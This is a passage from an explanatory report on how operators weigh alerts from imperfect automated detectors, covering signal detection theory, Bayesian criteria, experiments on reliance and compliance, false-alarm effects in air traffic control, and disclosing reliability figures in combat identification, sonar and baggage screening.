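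Verdicts also depend on the standard investigators choose. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted sensibly on the information he had and used, and called him prudent. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged the ship's captain on everything he could have known, including faults he could have understood and dealt with, and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The rising altitude shown on the *Vincennes*' consoles would have counted against Rogers under that standard.

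## How much weight should an operator give a detection, and how much do people give it?

An experimenter who knows which images contain a target can score every answer as right or wrong, and signal detection theory gives the best score that an operator and a machine could reach together. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared students with that ideal and found that they got less than half of the benefit that a good aid offered them.

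### The ideal rule

An operator can draw on how common targets are, on what they see or hear for themselves, and on the machine's report. If the operator's errors and the machine's are independent, Bayes' theorem combines all this by multiplying odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × *L*(own evidence) × *L*(machine's report)

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%. The prior odds come from the base rate, so they are 1 to 1 when targets and non-targets are equally common. *L* is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence when a target is present divided by its probability when none is. For a report it equals the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, *H*/*F*, and for silence it equals (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*). If a machine has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a report therefore multiplies the odds by 4 and silence divides them by 4.

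Suppose that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. The operator should then declare a target whenever the posterior odds are better than even, which happens when

*L*(own evidence) > 1 / (prior odds × *L*(machine's report))

The right-hand side is the operator's ideal criterion. A report lowers the criterion by making the denominator larger, while silence raises it. An operator may therefore be right to call a faint smudge a target after a report but not after silence, even if the smudge looks the same. If a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the criterion should be lower whether or not there was a report.

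In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin turned this result into a model of how people behave. In their contingent criterion model, as Bartlett and McCarley describe it, the machine gives its answer first, and the operator then judges the signal with a lenient criterion if the machine reported a detection and a strict one if it did not. Spain and Bliss cite Sorkin and Woods's analysis of human monitors, also from 1985, on operators who have no raw data, or cannot interpret it, and so have only the machine's recommendation to go on. In the formula, such an operator's own evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judgment depends only on the base rate and the machine's answer. The Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds to judge the Tornado was close to this position.

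An operator's criterion can still be strict after a detection lowers it. In the earlier example of 20 mines among 1,000 contacts, the prior odds of a mine are 1 to 49, and the sonar's report raises them to about 1 to 5. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should call the contact a mine only when their own evidence favours one by more than 5 to 1, rather than the 49 to 1 they would need without the report.

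### A worked example

In this example, targets and non-targets are equally common, and the operator has a sensitivity of 1.5. Working alone with an unbiased criterion, the operator is right 77% of the time, while the machine just described is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the machine is equally likely to miss a target whether or not the operator misses it, and the same holds for false alarms.

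*Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement to a set of experiments, gives a formula for where the operator should set the cutoff, *c*, on their own scale of evidence. The formula is *c* = ln(*β*)/*d*′, where *β* is the right-hand side of the inequality above. After a report, *β* is 1/4, so *c* is ln(1/4)/1.5, or −0.92. After silence, *c* is +0.92. Applying each cutoff to the two bell curves gives the operator's hit and false-alarm rates.

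| What the machine does | Odds of a target before looking | Ideal criterion (*c*) | Operator's hit rate | Operator's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1 to 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| Reports a target | 4 to 1 | −0.92 | 95% | 57% |
| Stays silent | 1 to 4 | +0.92 | 43% | 5% |

The machine reports 80% of the targets, and the operator accepts 95% of those. It stays silent on the other 20%, and the operator catches 43% of them. The pair's rates are therefore

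hit rate = 0.80 × 0.953 + 0.20 × 0.431 = 0.849

false-alarm rate = 0.20 × 0.569 + 0.80 × 0.047 = 0.151

Together, the operator and the detector are right about 85% of the time, more often than either alone. The ideal operator overrules about one report in eight and is right in about 70% of those cases. An operator who accepted every report, or often overruled them, would be less accurate.

If the machine reported how strong its evidence was, instead of only yes or no, the operator and machine together could do slightly better. Their sensitivities would combine as √(1.5² + 1.68²), or about 2.25, and they could be right 87% of the time.

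Most of the gain comes from moving the criterion in the right direction, so the operator can be fairly imprecise about how far to move it without losing much accuracy. Someone who moves it only half as far as they should, to −0.46 after a report and +0.46 after silence, would still be right about 83% of the time.

### When the same poor signal misleads both

It is optimistic to assume that the operator and the machine make errors independently. Fog, a weak echo or a cluttered seabed can make both wrong about the same contact, and each is then less able to correct the other.

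In the worked example, the operator and the machine are both wrong on about 4.5% of images. They agree on 66% of images, and when they agree they are right 93% of the time. If bad conditions made them both wrong on 15% of images, but left their overall accuracy at 77% for the operator and 80% for the machine, they would agree on 87% of images and be right only 83% of the time when they agreed. An operator who judged by how often the machine agreed with them would feel more confident in the second situation, even though the two are less likely to be right when they agree.

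Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining the operator's evidence with the machine's. If their random errors have a correlation of 0.5, combining the evidence ideally gives the right answer about 81% of the time, only one percentage point more than the machine alone. An operator who multiplied the likelihood ratios as if they were independent would partly count the same evidence twice. This risk is greater for a sonar operator who studies the same record the software used than for a diver, who brings a different kind of evidence.

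### How far people fall short of the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley recruited 113 people in Australia for three experiments. Each participant judged whether an image made of random blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. In the cover story, the participants were geologists sorting a fictional mineral with a device that tested its chemistry. They knew the device was right 93% of the time, and after every trial they learned whether their own answer was right.

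Without the aid, participants had a hit rate of about 82% and a false-alarm rate of about 14%. With it, they were right about 90% of the time. The aid helped, but participants would have done even better by copying its answer on every trial.

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". A higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Participants who used this aid benefited no more than those whose aid only named a colour. In the third experiment, participants also earned points for correct answers and lost points for errors, but there was little sign that this had an effect.

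Bartlett and McCarley compared the aided scores with seven ways in which a person might combine two opinions. Pooled over the three experiments, the differences in sensitivity were these:

| Strategy | Predicted sensitivity minus observed |
|---|---|
| Weigh the aid's evidence and one's own by how sensitive each is | +1.00 |
| Give both kinds of evidence equal weight | +0.92 |
| Use the aid's yes or no with ideal contingent criteria | +0.69 |
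| Report a target if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' sensitivity by 0.54 on average. Ideal use of its yes-or-no answers would have raised it by about 1.23, and ideal use of the strength ratings by about 1.54. The only strategy that participants clearly beat was tossing a coin.

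Their criteria moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated averages were −0.54 after "orange" (which counted as the target) and +0.60 after "blue", compared with ideal values of −1.19 and +1.19. Earlier studies had found the same pattern, including one by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on combat identification.

Another account fits the data equally well: participants may have made up their own minds first and then, when the aid disagreed, deferred to it on a fixed share of trials. That share would have to vary across participants from almost never to almost always, with no typical value. Bartlett and McCarley find this less plausible than a consistent half-sized shift, though they say the scores alone are not enough to tell which account is right. If people shift their criterion, they will overrule the aid more often when they are very sure of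 what they saw, whereas if they defer at random, their certainty will make no difference.

The result extends beyond coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it with people looking for a target in a simulated security check. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found "highly inefficient" use of an aid that helped people decide whether two faces belonged to the same person. Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* suggests that displaying the aid's answers differently has not solved the problem either.

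Distrust of machines may not fully explain this, because people adjust their criteria too little in other settings too. Bartlett and McCarley point out that observers in detection tasks generally do so when targets become more common, or when the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms change. An operator may believe that the aid is right 93% of the time and still adjust their own judgement too little.

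Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Few people know enough to weigh two sources optimally, but giving them equal weight would have worked almost as well. A simple rule such as "give way when the rating is high" might have too. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants were saving effort. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told participants to use their own best judgement and that they were free to disagree with the aid. Participants received ten dollars for a 45-minute task involving dots, which gave them little reason to do better. A crew that might lose its ship has a stronger reason, but also less time to think.

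A shift towards the machine's answer can be partly sound even when it looks like automation bias. In Spain and Bliss's radar-image experiment, students who saw poor images without an aid reported a target in 57% of the images that had none. That figure rose to 81% when the aid stated 75% confidence and fell to 41% when it stated 25%. Spain and Bliss compare the rise to automation bias. But the ideal operator in the worked example also makes more false alarms after a report (57% against 23%), in exchange for more hits. To show that the students shifted too far, one would have to work out the best criterion for images of that quality and compare it with theirs.

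### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon published the best-known estimate of how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to improve people's performance. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people respond to alarms, describes their method. They took 35 data points from 20 studies in which people had worked both with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to the gain or loss in performance. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

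The figure is a rough average. Reliability explained 41% of the variance between the data points, so other factors also had a large effect on whether an aid helped. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% (a sensitivity of 1.35). They noted that people may keep relying on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

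In theory no aid with any information in it need do harm, because the operator can give it as little weight as it deserves. The operator in the worked example, who is right 77% of the time alone, could reach 81% with an aid that is right 70% of the time. Too small a shift in the criterion would forfeit part of this gain but would not turn it into a loss. For the aid to do harm through the operator's criterion, the operator would have to treat it as if it were right about 88% of the time or more. (An aid can also do harm by distracting people or taking up their time.)

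That seems to contradict the finding that people give a 93%-reliable aid too little weight. Both can be true if people adjust the weight too little for differences in reliability, and so underuse good aids and overuse poor ones. Lee and See call this poor resolution. Schuler's summary of experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues supports part of this explanation. Participants classified underwater vessels with an aid that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. They adjusted to the aid they had, but slowly, and at first they tended to use it too little. None of these studies shows the same people overusing a poor aid and underusing a good one, so the explanation remains tentative.

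The break-even point should also depend on how accurate operators are without the aid. If an operator defers to the aid in a random share of disagreements, the operator's accuracy rises when the aid is the more accurate of the two and falls when it is the less accurate. The 70% figure may therefore reflect the people and tasks in those 20 studies as much as aids in general. A novice who is right 60% of the time could benefit from an aid that would make an expert less accurate.

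Another difficulty is that overall accuracy, used as the only measure of reliability, is a poor guide when targets are rare. The estimate also does not mean that 70% of alerts have to be true, so the sonar whose reports were right 16% of the time could still be well worth having. Schuler adds that Wickens and Dixon did not consider whether people could check an alert for themselves.

Most operators have more than one task. Wickens and Dixon found that people with poor aids protected performance on their other tasks. A watchkeeper who relies on a mediocre detector may be doing so to free up time for the radio, but this would count as a mistake if only detection were scored.

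A direct test is consistent with the average but doesn't settle the question. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's discrimination, but a 60%-reliable aid did not. Even an ideal operator would gain very little from a 60%-reliable aid, less than one percentage point in the worked example, so we should expect to find no benefit if people sensibly ignore the aid.

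### False alarms and misses

Meyer's distinction suggests that false alarms should damage compliance and misses should damage reliance on silence. The likelihood ratios show that the separation can't be complete. Suppose targets and non-targets are equally common, and make the machine from the worked example worse in one way at a time:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | A report is right | Silence is right |
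|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 75% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 67% |

More false alarms mainly devalue alerts, but they also make silence slightly less trustworthy, because the machine is silent on fewer harmless objects while missing as many targets as before. More misses mainly devalue silence, but they also make alerts slightly less trustworthy. An operator who loses a little trust in silence after false alarms, or in alerts after misses, may therefore be judging well. To show that people generalise unfairly, an experimenter has to hold the predictive value of silence constant while changing that of alerts, as Wiczorek and colleagues did with their red and green cues.

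Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that false alarms and misses had mostly separate effects. According to Schuler, their participants flew ten simulated missions while also watching gauges for system failures. There were ten failures, and the automated aid was set to give either five false alarms or five misses. Participants monitored the gauges less well when the aid gave false alarms. When it missed failures, they did worse at their other tasks, presumably because they had to keep watching the gauges themselves.

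Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found more spillover in the joystick experiment described earlier, which they published in a journal in 2007. Schuler reports that, in the journal version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid also steered worse than students with no aid. However, that aid was silent on only eight of 80 trials, so the students had few chances to learn from experience that its silence was always right.

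Other experiments do not agree that false alarms are the worse error.

- Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better when a lower threshold gave them four false alarms for every miss than when the two errors were equally frequent.
- Gérard and Manzey (2010), in a simulated chemical plant, found that small changes in how often silence was right altered people's behaviour strongly, and that alarms had no comparable effect. They varied the base rate to produce these changes, though, so alarms became more trustworthy whenever silence became less so.
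- *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett's thesis, reports a baggage-screening experiment with a 95%-reliable aid in which false alarms did no more harm than misses.

The last result may reflect how few errors a 95%-reliable aid makes. Wickens and Colcombe's finding needs more explanation, because it runs against the idea that operators hate false alarms. When a traffic display misses a threat, nothing prompts the pilot to look again, whereas a false alarm does prompt a look. Operators can accept many false alarms if each one takes only a glance to check. Wickens and Colcombe also noted that it may matter how obvious an error is. A collision warning with no aircraft in sight is plainly wrong, and a subtler mistake may put people off less.

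In Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier studies, people complied with alerts more often when alerts were more often right, and relied on silence more when silence was more often right (regression coefficients of 0.74 and 0.89). Schuler then ran an experiment in which 125 participants did a tracking task and searched images for threats with one of five versions of an aid. They adjusted their response to alarms according to how often alarms were right, and their response to silence according to how often silence was right, and the two adjustments were largely independent.

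The broad pattern Meyer proposed therefore holds up well. Some experiments, mainly with aids that erred very often, support the further claim that false alarms make people trust an aid less when it is silent. Operators and designers should watch for this possibility.

### Do frequent false alerts make people ignore true ones?

The cry-wolf effect is easy to produce in a laboratory. Manzey and colleagues (2014), whose work Schuler summarises, put people in charge of a simulated chemical plant and gave them a second task to keep them busy. The alarm's sensitivity and threshold stayed the same throughout. Only the base rate changed, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. In the first experiment participants could not check an alarm, and when few alarms were true they left many unanswered. (When the researchers let other participants check, people ignored far fewer.)

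Ignoring most alarms of this kind may be sensible if nine in ten are false and each response takes time from another job. Bartlett and McCarley cite work by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) on probability matching, in which people answer roughly the same share of alarms as are true. This is harder to defend, because if 75% of alarms are true and the operator can't tell which, answering every alarm is correct 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% is correct only 62.5% of the time.

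The best field evidence comes from American air traffic control, and it does not show the effect. Software warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five control centres. The tracks showed whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

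About 47% of the alerts were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation, so false alerts do not seem to have led air traffic controllers to ignore the system. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

That early action probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. A controller watches the aircraft approach each other on the radar screen and knows where they are supposed to be going. Under the ideal rule, a controller with such strong evidence should depend little on the alert, so losing trust in alerts would change the decision little. Participants in Manzey's first experiment had no such evidence. An air-defence operator who sees only a symbol labelled "hostile" is more like those participants than like the controller.

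The field study is also a limited test because it compares only five false-alert rates, one per centre, and the centres may have differed in their traffic or in how controllers worked. Comparing centres also would not reveal an effect if false alerts had made controllers at all five equally sceptical.

Counting unanswered alerts would not be a better test. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* examined records from control centres, approach control and towers, and found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. A controller who has already turned an aircraft has no reason to respond when the warning appears. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were nuisances, against the 47% that Wickens and colleagues counted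 as false. Their estimate drew partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it may count as nuisances some useful alerts that controllers had learned to ignore, and it cannot show whether controllers learn to do this.

Some systems also produce a far higher share of false alerts than the ones in the 2009 study. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. Controllers there have almost no experience of the warning being right. The American results come from centres where about half the alerts were true, so they are a poor guide to how these controllers will respond to the next true alert.

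## Does telling operators how reliable the system is improve their decisions?

Air traffic controllers can learn from experience how often their alerts are false, but newcomers and air-defence crews often cannot. One remedy is to tell them how reliable the system is. Experiments in combat identification, mine detection and baggage screening suggest that this often changes how operators respond to the system, but less often makes their decisions more accurate.

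### Which figure the decision needs

Designers can tell operators how often the system is right overall, how often its alerts (or silences) are right, or how confident it is in the current detection. These figures can differ widely for the same system. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, simulated a threat detector at two levels of reliability, with a real threat on 15 of every 50 trials.

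| | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| An alert is right | 54% | 78% |
| Silence is right | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 87% | 93% |
| Correct-rejection rate (harmless cases left unreported) | 69% | 89% |

An operator deciding whether to act on an alert from the less reliable detector needs to know that 54% of its alerts are correct. Someone who knew only the overall accuracy would overestimate how often the detector is right when it gives an alert and underestimate how often it is right when it doesn't.

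A predictive value already combines two parts of the ideal rule, the prior odds of a target and the machine's evidence, so the operator only has to add what they see for themselves. With the less reliable detector, the odds of a threat are 13 to 11 after an alert and 1 to 12 without one. Hit and false-alarm rates would be just as useful to someone who knew the base rate and could do the calculation, but few people can do it in their heads.

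An honest confidence level for the single detection is better still. The 54% is an average over alerts that rest on strong evidence and alerts that rest on weak evidence, and a confidence level separates them. (Whether a neural network's confidence score is honest is a question of its own.)

Du and colleagues split 60 people into three groups and gave each group different reliability figures. One group received the overall accuracy, another the two predictive values, and the third the hit and correct-rejection rates. Participants steered with a joystick and also had to report any threat in a set of drone photographs. They could see only one display at a time, so they lost steering points by checking the photographs. Before starting, everyone worked through an example to show that they understood their figures, which then stayed on the screen.

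Participants' behavior when the detector was silent depended heavily on which reliability figures they knew. With the less reliable detector, participants who knew the predictive values carried on without checking 84% of the time, compared with 47% of those who knew the overall accuracy and 38% of those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. With the more reliable detector, the shares were 91%, 80% and 60%, respectively. The group that knew the hit and correct-rejection rates also had the lowest total scores, while the other two groups scored about the same as each other.

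The extra points came from steering. All three groups detected threats about equally well, and the kind of reliability figure did not significantly affect how often they acted on an alert without checking it. The predictive values mainly helped people decide when they could safely look elsewhere.

Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal rate of reliance on the system's silence when that silence is right 92% of the time, but this is probability matching again. If every silence looks the same, the best policy is generally to check all of them or none. The total scores are therefore better evidence than how closely reliance matched reliability. Every group also received a reliability figure, so the experiment compares kinds of disclosure but cannot show whether any of them is better than telling people nothing. Participants did not know the base rate, so the hit and correct-rejection rates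 were harder for them to use than they would be for a crew with a fair idea of how many targets to expect.

### Combat identification and the answer "unknown"

Infantry can carry a small version of IFF. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of three years of Canadian defence research, describes a laser interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. If the interrogator gets no valid reply, the aid reports "unknown", which covers enemies, civilians and friends whose transponders have failed.

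People can read too much or too little into an "unknown" result. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) used a simulated aid that showed a blue light for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. With only two states, a soldier can easily take the dark one to mean "enemy". Calling it "unknown" suggests that the aid has provided no information, even though a missing reply does make an enemy more likely.

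The chance that an "unknown" person is an enemy depends on who else is around. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one friend in five fails to reply to the aid, and that enemies and civilians never reply. Among 50 enemies and 50 friends, the aid will label 60 people "unknown", and 83% of them will be enemies. Among 10 enemies, 80 friends and 10 civilians, it will label 36 people "unknown", and only 28% of them will be enemies. Soldiers therefore need to know what share of "unknown" people are enemies in the place they are patrolling.

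In an early laboratory study, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001), 91 college students looked for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base. They worked with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of reliability, misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was more common than disuse, with overall rates of 27% and 13%.

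That imbalance alone does not show that the students trusted the aid too much. If the rates are the shares of wrong advice they followed and of right advice they rejected, an ideal operator would show the same imbalance. The operator in the earlier worked example, who is right 77% of the time alone, should follow about 32% of the wrong advice from a 60%-reliable aid and reject about 15% of its right advice. With a 90%-reliable aid, the ideal shares would be about 76% and 1%, so even an operator who uses a good aid well will usually follow its wrong advice.

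*Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), one of the experiments that Bryant summarises, tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. Participants had to tell friends from enemies with an aid whose answer "friend" was always right. Half of them also learned how likely the answer "unknown" was to mean an enemy.

The researchers measured reliance by response bias, or how readily a participant fired. They could calculate the ideal bias for each condition from the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome, then compare it with the observed bias. A participant who fired too readily after "unknown" was relying on the aid too much, and one who held back too often was relying on it too little. This measure is better than counting how often people agree with the aid, because a participant who recognises an enemy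 uniform will agree with the aid without relying on it. However, it can't separate distrust from people's general tendency to adjust their response bias too little.

According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and those who knew the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. Participants' beliefs about its reliability were correlated with their trust, and their trust with their reliance. But belief and reliance were not closely correlated, so a correct belief did not guarantee appropriate reliance. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and how it gave its answer affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance.

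The Canadian group then tested ways of displaying reliability (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011). They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a graphic that degraded as reliability fell, and placed the information either within the identification symbol or apart from it. Participants distinguished targets better with the mesh, and relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both identity and reliability. The combined symbol may have helped because participants could not read the identity without also seeing how reliable it was.

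Knowing a system's overall accuracy can also help people who supervise several machines. Du and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw in which participants worked with four drones that identified targets as enemy or friendly. Participants who knew how often the identifications were correct used the drones more appropriately and performed better.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) reports the only combat-identification experiment described here that used live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to varying degrees. The aid's reliability clearly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, and the size of this effect depended on how well they could see. The number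 of threats they missed did not change significantly. The experiment compared levels of reliability but did not test the effect of telling soldiers how reliable the aid was.

Bryant's project had also planned a field evaluation, but cancelled it for lack of a suitable exercise. Organisers were reluctant to disrupt training for an experiment. At one exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who were key decision-makers, supplied no data because they were helping to run the event. The evidence for disclosure in combat identification therefore comes mainly from simulations.

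### Sonar mine detection

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested disclosure with an automated aid for finding mines in sonar images. They inserted synthetic mines into images of the seabed, matching the noise and shadows to make the mines look natural. Seventy adults from a university community, none of them trained sonar operators, clicked where they thought a mine lay or pressed "no mine". When the aid reported a mine, it drew a rectangle around the location.

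After a training block with feedback, each participant completed two blocks of 50 images without the aid and two blocks of 100 images with it. Half the images in every block contained a mine. The aid had a low false-alarm rate in one aided block and a high one in the other, but the researchers adjusted its miss rate so that its sensitivity (*d*′ = 2.00) and overall accuracy were the same in both.

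| Aid's setting | Mines reported (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Overall accuracy | An alert is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 39 | 6 | 83% | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 45 | 12 | 83% | 79% | 88% |

The change of setting would not have been detectable from overall accuracy. Half the participants learned of it from a script that gave the false-alarm rate. The others were told only that the aid was imperfect and that its false alarms could be adjusted. Nobody received feedback on their answers during these blocks.

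The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid's false-alarm rate was higher, with their response-bias score falling from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one. The informed participants' scores, 1.12 and 1.09, did not differ significantly. The setting had no significant effect on trust in either group, a result that does not support the idea that false alarms do more damage than misses. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) does not support that idea either. Its simulated baggage-screening experiment found no general difference between the two errors in their effects on speed or accuracy.

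Informed participants trusted the aid more than uninformed ones, though the difference was small and only just significant (*p* = .040). Knowing the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve their ability to tell mines from other objects, or their confidence in that ability.

Knocton and colleagues regard the informed group's steadier bias as a sign of more appropriate reliance, and the ideal rule partly supports this. At the high setting, an operator should give less weight to an alert and more to the absence of one. These adjustments nearly cancel, so an ideal operator would report a mine in about half the images at either setting. But an operator who ignored the aid would also have a steady bias, though the informed group's higher trust makes this explanation less likely.

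Accuracy was discouraging in both groups. Participants were right on 70% of images in the first block without the aid and 84% in the second, so they were still learning during the experiment. With the aid, they were right on 81% at the low setting and 82% at the high setting, and their sensitivity at the high setting was significantly worse than in the second unaided block. An unbiased operator who is right 84% of the time alone could reach about 90% with the aid at either setting, if its errors were independent of the operator's.

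The disclosure had flaws. According to the script, the aid would give false alarms on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those rates applied only to images without a mine, and the true rates across all images were 12% and 6%. The printed script also pairs the high setting with detecting "fewer" mines, when it detected more, though this may be an error in the article. Stating more clearly how often alerts and silences were correct might have worked better, and Knocton and colleagues recommend testing predictive values next.

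### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, replaces yes or no with several levels of confidence. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared the two kinds in simulated subway baggage screening, where 30 of every 100 bags contained a knife, gun or other forbidden item. Participants knew whether their system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 80%, the messages had these meanings:

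| Alarm | Message | Bags per 100 | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Danger | 38 | 63% |
| Yes-or-no | Safe | 62 | 10% |
| Graded | Danger | 22 | 77% |
| Graded | Warning | 16 | 44% |
| Graded | Possible safe | 20 | 20% |
| Graded | Safe | 42 | 5% |

The extra levels would do little for a screener who never looked at the images. Treating "warning" as probably harmless would reduce errors from 20 to 18 per 100 bags, but would cause the screener to miss seven forbidden items. The levels are more useful for deciding where to look. The 36 bags marked "warning" or "possible safe" contain 11 of the 30 forbidden items, so a screener short of time should examine those most carefully.

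Zhou found that graded alarms did not consistently help at any level of system reliability. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two kinds of alarm gave similar results. At 90%, participants were significantly worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones with the graded alarm. Their average sensitivity with it was 1.87, well below the 2.56 that the system achieved alone.

This is weak evidence against graded alarms. Only 18 participants provided usable data, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused people could have changed a group's average considerably. At 90% reliability, only 16 bags in 100 carried an uncertain message, so it is hard to attribute such a large drop to the messages. Zhou recruited 21 people and explains only one exclusion, a man whose accuracy was lower than the system's. Excluding people for that reason is questionable in a study whose main finding is that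 a group performed worse than the system.

A graded alarm cannot harm an ideal operator, who could always treat "danger" and "warning" alike. Real operators have to learn what each level means and may spend time wondering about it. Du and colleagues tested only yes-or-no alerts, but they found in reviewing earlier work on graded alarms that people generally trusted and followed alerts more when the stated likelihood was higher. People evidently understand the order of the levels, but this does not establish that they detect more targets. In a 2017 sonar experiment by Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues, participants saw rings indicating how likely each simulated return was to be a target, yet they became no better overall at telling targets from noise. Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments had the same result with numerical ratings.

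Graded alarms may help more when operators have other work, because the alarms can help them decide what to check. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, giving participants predictive values improved their steering but did not change their detection. Zhou's participants only had to examine bags, with nine seconds for each, so the study could not measure this benefit.

### When disclosure fails

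A reliability figure from a test may not apply where the operator is working. In the experiment by Knocton and colleagues, half the images contained a mine. If only 20 of every 1,000 objects were mines, the share of correct alerts would fall from 87% to about 12% at the low sonar setting and from 79% to about 7% at the high one. The hit and false-alarm rates would carry over better, provided that the seabed and the mines were similar. Planners could use those rates and a local estimate of how common mines are to calculate the predictive value, and give it to the operator before the search. They would have to recalculate it whenever conditions changed, as conditions did on the *Gettysburg* when its IFF began to fail.

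An average reliability figure can mislead operators even in the area where it was measured. Suppose a sonar's alerts are right 90% of the time over sand and 30% over rock. If the two seabeds produce equal numbers of alerts, the average is 60%, which is too low for sand and too high for rock. Similarly, a Patriot crew that knew only how often its system classified tracks correctly would have known little about how often it mistook an aircraft for a missile.

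Du and colleagues describe only one direct attempt to give operators separate reliability figures for separate conditions. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that an automated gauge monitor's reliability was "slightly under 100%" in one context and "slightly above 50%" in another. They found no evidence of better trust or performance than in an earlier study without this information. The test made it hard for disclosure to show a benefit, because the figures were vague and were in effect hit rates, the kind of figure that helped least in the later experiment.

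People may also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate confidence level. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, gave 115 people a radar-image task like the one in Spain and Bliss's experiment, with the same three levels of stated confidence (75%, 50% and 25%). Participants' trust was inappropriate when the stated confidence was low. Spain concluded that they had judged the ratings by loose analogy instead of working out what they implied. If half of all images contain a target, a rating of 25% is as informative as one of 75%, because it should lower the viewer's estimate of the chance of a target by as much as 75% should raise it. Someone who ignores the aid because they take 25% to mean it is uncertain loses that information.

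Operators sometimes understand a warning but cannot act on it. Bryant and Smith gave 24 people a hand-held display of friendly soldiers' positions to help them avoid shooting friends in a simulated patrol. When the researchers delayed the positions by ten seconds, participants shot at friends significantly more often, and telling them about the delay made no difference. They may have noticed the lag before anyone mentioned it, which would have narrowed the gap between the two conditions. But someone who knows the positions are ten seconds old still does not know where a moving friend is now. Holding fire until the display caught up would have been safer, but participants leaned strongly towards shooting whether or not they had been told about the delay.

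## What does training change?

Telling operators about a system's errors helps little if they cannot recognise an error, or if they notice one and say nothing. Inquiries after shootdowns therefore tend to recommend more training, as Fogarty did after the *Vincennes* and the Army's board did after the Patriot losses. But "training" covers several activities that affect different parts of the decision, and researchers have tested some of them much less than others.

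### Four kinds of training

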